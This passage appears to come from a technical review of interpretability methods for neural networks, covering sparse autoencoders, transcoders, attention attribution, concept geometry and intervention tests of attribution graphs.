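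Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head gives every pair of tokens a score for how strongly one should draw on the other. Replacing both activation vectors with their latents splits the score into

sum over *i* and *j* of *aᵢbⱼ*(*uᵢ*ᵀ*Mvⱼ*), plus terms for biases and errors.

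Here *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are latents at the two tokens, *uᵢ* and *vⱼ* are their directions, and *M* is a matrix specific to the head. Each term is the contribution of one pair of latents. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from those heads' scores, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

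This gain came with new limitations. To work out which heads carried each contribution, Kamath and colleagues switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders, because the number of paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder latents. With sparse autoencoders, contributions through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt. The new method explains a head's score for each pair of tokens, but not automatically why the head attended to one token over the others. In the multiple-choice example, the method found latents for "correct answer" that guided attention to B, but error nodes hid part of how the model computed those latents.

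### How an autoencoder's design limits what it finds

Hindupur and colleagues argue that every sparse autoencoder limits which concepts its latents can represent. The function *g* in the first step determines the shape of the region of activation vectors that can switch a latent on. If a concept occupies a region of a different shape, no single latent will correspond to it.

The paper compares its own design, SpaDE, with three common ones. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest values. SpaDE measures the distance from *x* to a set of stored points, so its latents resemble prototypes more than directions, a little like the sentence prototypes in ProtoSurE.

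| Design | Where one latent is active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Within certain ranges of direction | Concepts differ in direction and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a stored point | Concepts are far apart |

Suppose a network represents small, medium and large loans as three clusters in a row. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, and any side that contains the medium loans also contains the small or the large ones, so no latent can be active for medium loans alone. Two latents, "medium or large" and "large", could still reconstruct the activations well. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that each concept has its own latent.

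Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in two dimensions. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate, but no more than 0.5 for one that a straight line couldn't. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs used more latents for the more complex clusters.

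They also tested two trained networks. One was a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while the ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. The other was DINOv2, a vision model, which they tested on ten classes of images. SpaDE's best latents matched the classes more closely than those of the other designs, and matched four classes perfectly, including French horns and petrol pumps.

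These results are good evidence that the design matters, but weaker evidence for using SpaDE on a large language model, which Hindupur and colleagues didn't test. They designed SpaDE around the two properties in their synthetic tests and studied only concepts that exclude each other, whereas a sentence can be polite, French and about loans at once. They don't claim that SpaDE is the best choice in general.

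### Concepts that are not single directions

Some concepts don't seem to be single directions. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. Other researchers found that refusing a request involves several directions.

Suppose a model spaces the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. An autoencoder could represent them exactly with four latents, for up, down, left and right, or with seven, one for each day. If *R* adds up the latents' activations, the penalty averages about 1.27 per day with four latents but 1 with seven, so training favours seven. The surrogate then identifies every day correctly, but a list of its latents doesn't show that Sunday is next to Monday. A researcher would have to compare the latents' directions to find the circle.

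Olah treats this as a problem of simplicity. If many separate latents approximate a circle accurately, the description is true but harder to understand than it needs to be. That seems right for reading the activations, but the two descriptions may still give people different ideas of how the model works. Ameisen and colleagues compare their account of addition with concurrent work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who explained it through repeating patterns like positions on a clock. The two accounts overlap, but some important latents, such as one for sums starting with 95, don't fit the clock description.

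*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts two ways to describe such shapes, with directions or with points. A sum of directions can extend without limit, while a weighted average of stored points stays between them. The choice is similar to the one between open and closed boxes, because a weighted average, like a closed box, stops where the examples stop, and a sum of directions does not.

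### Different surrogates, different accounts

Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it couldn't show the chain's interactions with latents for Denmark. If the original model does use such a chain, the shorter graph is wrong about the steps.

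The sparsity penalty can encourage such shortcuts. A network for the exactly-one rule might detect "only income is high" and "only savings are high" in its first layer, then approve the applicant in its second layer if it finds either. A cross-layer latent that detects one of these cases can also produce the approval directly. The surrogate then needs one active latent instead of two and gives the correct decision for every applicant, but its graph leaves out the network's second step.

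How the surrogate enforces sparsity also affects the graph. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 36 layers. One version kept ten latents active in every layer, while another kept the 360 highest-scoring latents across all layers. The second version used about 14 latents in layer 16 but fewer than one on average in the last layer. The two versions left almost the same share of variance unexplained, at 27.6% and 27.1%. Researchers therefore can't use the number of active latents in a layer to tell how much that layer does.

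The problem of equally faithful surrogates also arises inside the network, because the same design can give different latents when training starts from different random weights. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that only about 30% of the latents in a 32,000-latent transcoder had a close match in a second training run, compared with about 2% in a transcoder with a million latents.

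Over three-quarters of the matched latents in the smaller transcoder corresponded to single neurons in the original MLP. Latents of this kind made up about half of all active latents in the later layers of 13 public transcoders. The other latents did worse at predicting how the MLP's output changes when its input changes slightly, which suggests they aren't just another description of the same computation.

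Shabalin and Piotrowski then used the neurons as a surrogate, keeping only the most active ones and adding a trained linear correction. This surrogate matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely than the transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Ameisen and colleagues, who used no such correction, had found neurons worse on both measures. Transcoders still have a richer vocabulary of features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best latent for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, that latent activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did.

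Other researchers have changed the hypothesis class. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) replaces an MLP with many small linear layers and uses only a few of them for each input. It reports a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders. An explanation from this surrogate would list the linear maps it used, not the directions it added up.

### Testing an account on the original model

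Ameisen and colleagues, who defend these surrogates, treat each graph as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model, not as proof. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes such a test with a transcoder. To change a latent from *z* to *z*′, researchers multiply the difference *z*′ − *z* by the latent's direction, add the result to the real MLP's output, and let the rest of the original model run. Because this is a new query to the original model, it can show that the surrogate is wrong.

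The graph for "36+59=" implied that the model computed the last digit and the rough size of the answer on separate paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed, as the graph implied. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 plus 9, but they caution against concluding much from this, because suppressing the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest.

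They also tested many pairs of latents, comparing the earlier latent's influence on the later one in the graph with the effect of switching off the earlier latent in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are informative about which latents affect which. The graphs are less reliable for effects that span many layers. One layer after a change, the local replacement and the original model responded in fairly similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

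The case studies were less demanding tests because the researchers usually changed several latents at once, kept attention fixed, and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. Success under those conditions is stronger evidence for a graph's broad outline than for its individual links.

Olah gives an example where a finer test would expose a false account. The original network turns each number in a list into its absolute value, handling each number separately. He trained a transcoder on data in which one list, three ones followed by zeros, appeared 5% of the time. The transcoder learned a latent for that list, because one active latent is sparser than three. Its output for the list was nearly right, but it produced that output by recognising the whole list, which the original network never did. Changing only the first number reveals the difference, because this affects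 only the first output in the original network, while the transcoder's extra latent affects the first three outputs.

Olah added a penalty when the surrogate responded differently from the original model to small changes in the input, and the false latent disappeared. He describes the work as very preliminary. He also expects a perfect match would be undesirable in real models, because some of their responses to small changes are side effects of storing many concepts in the same neurons.

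Interventions can also settle some disagreements between surrogates. In the imagined network for the exactly-one rule, a researcher could block the first layer's output before it reaches the second. The cross-layer surrogate predicts that approvals would continue, because its latents produce them directly, but they would stop in the original network.
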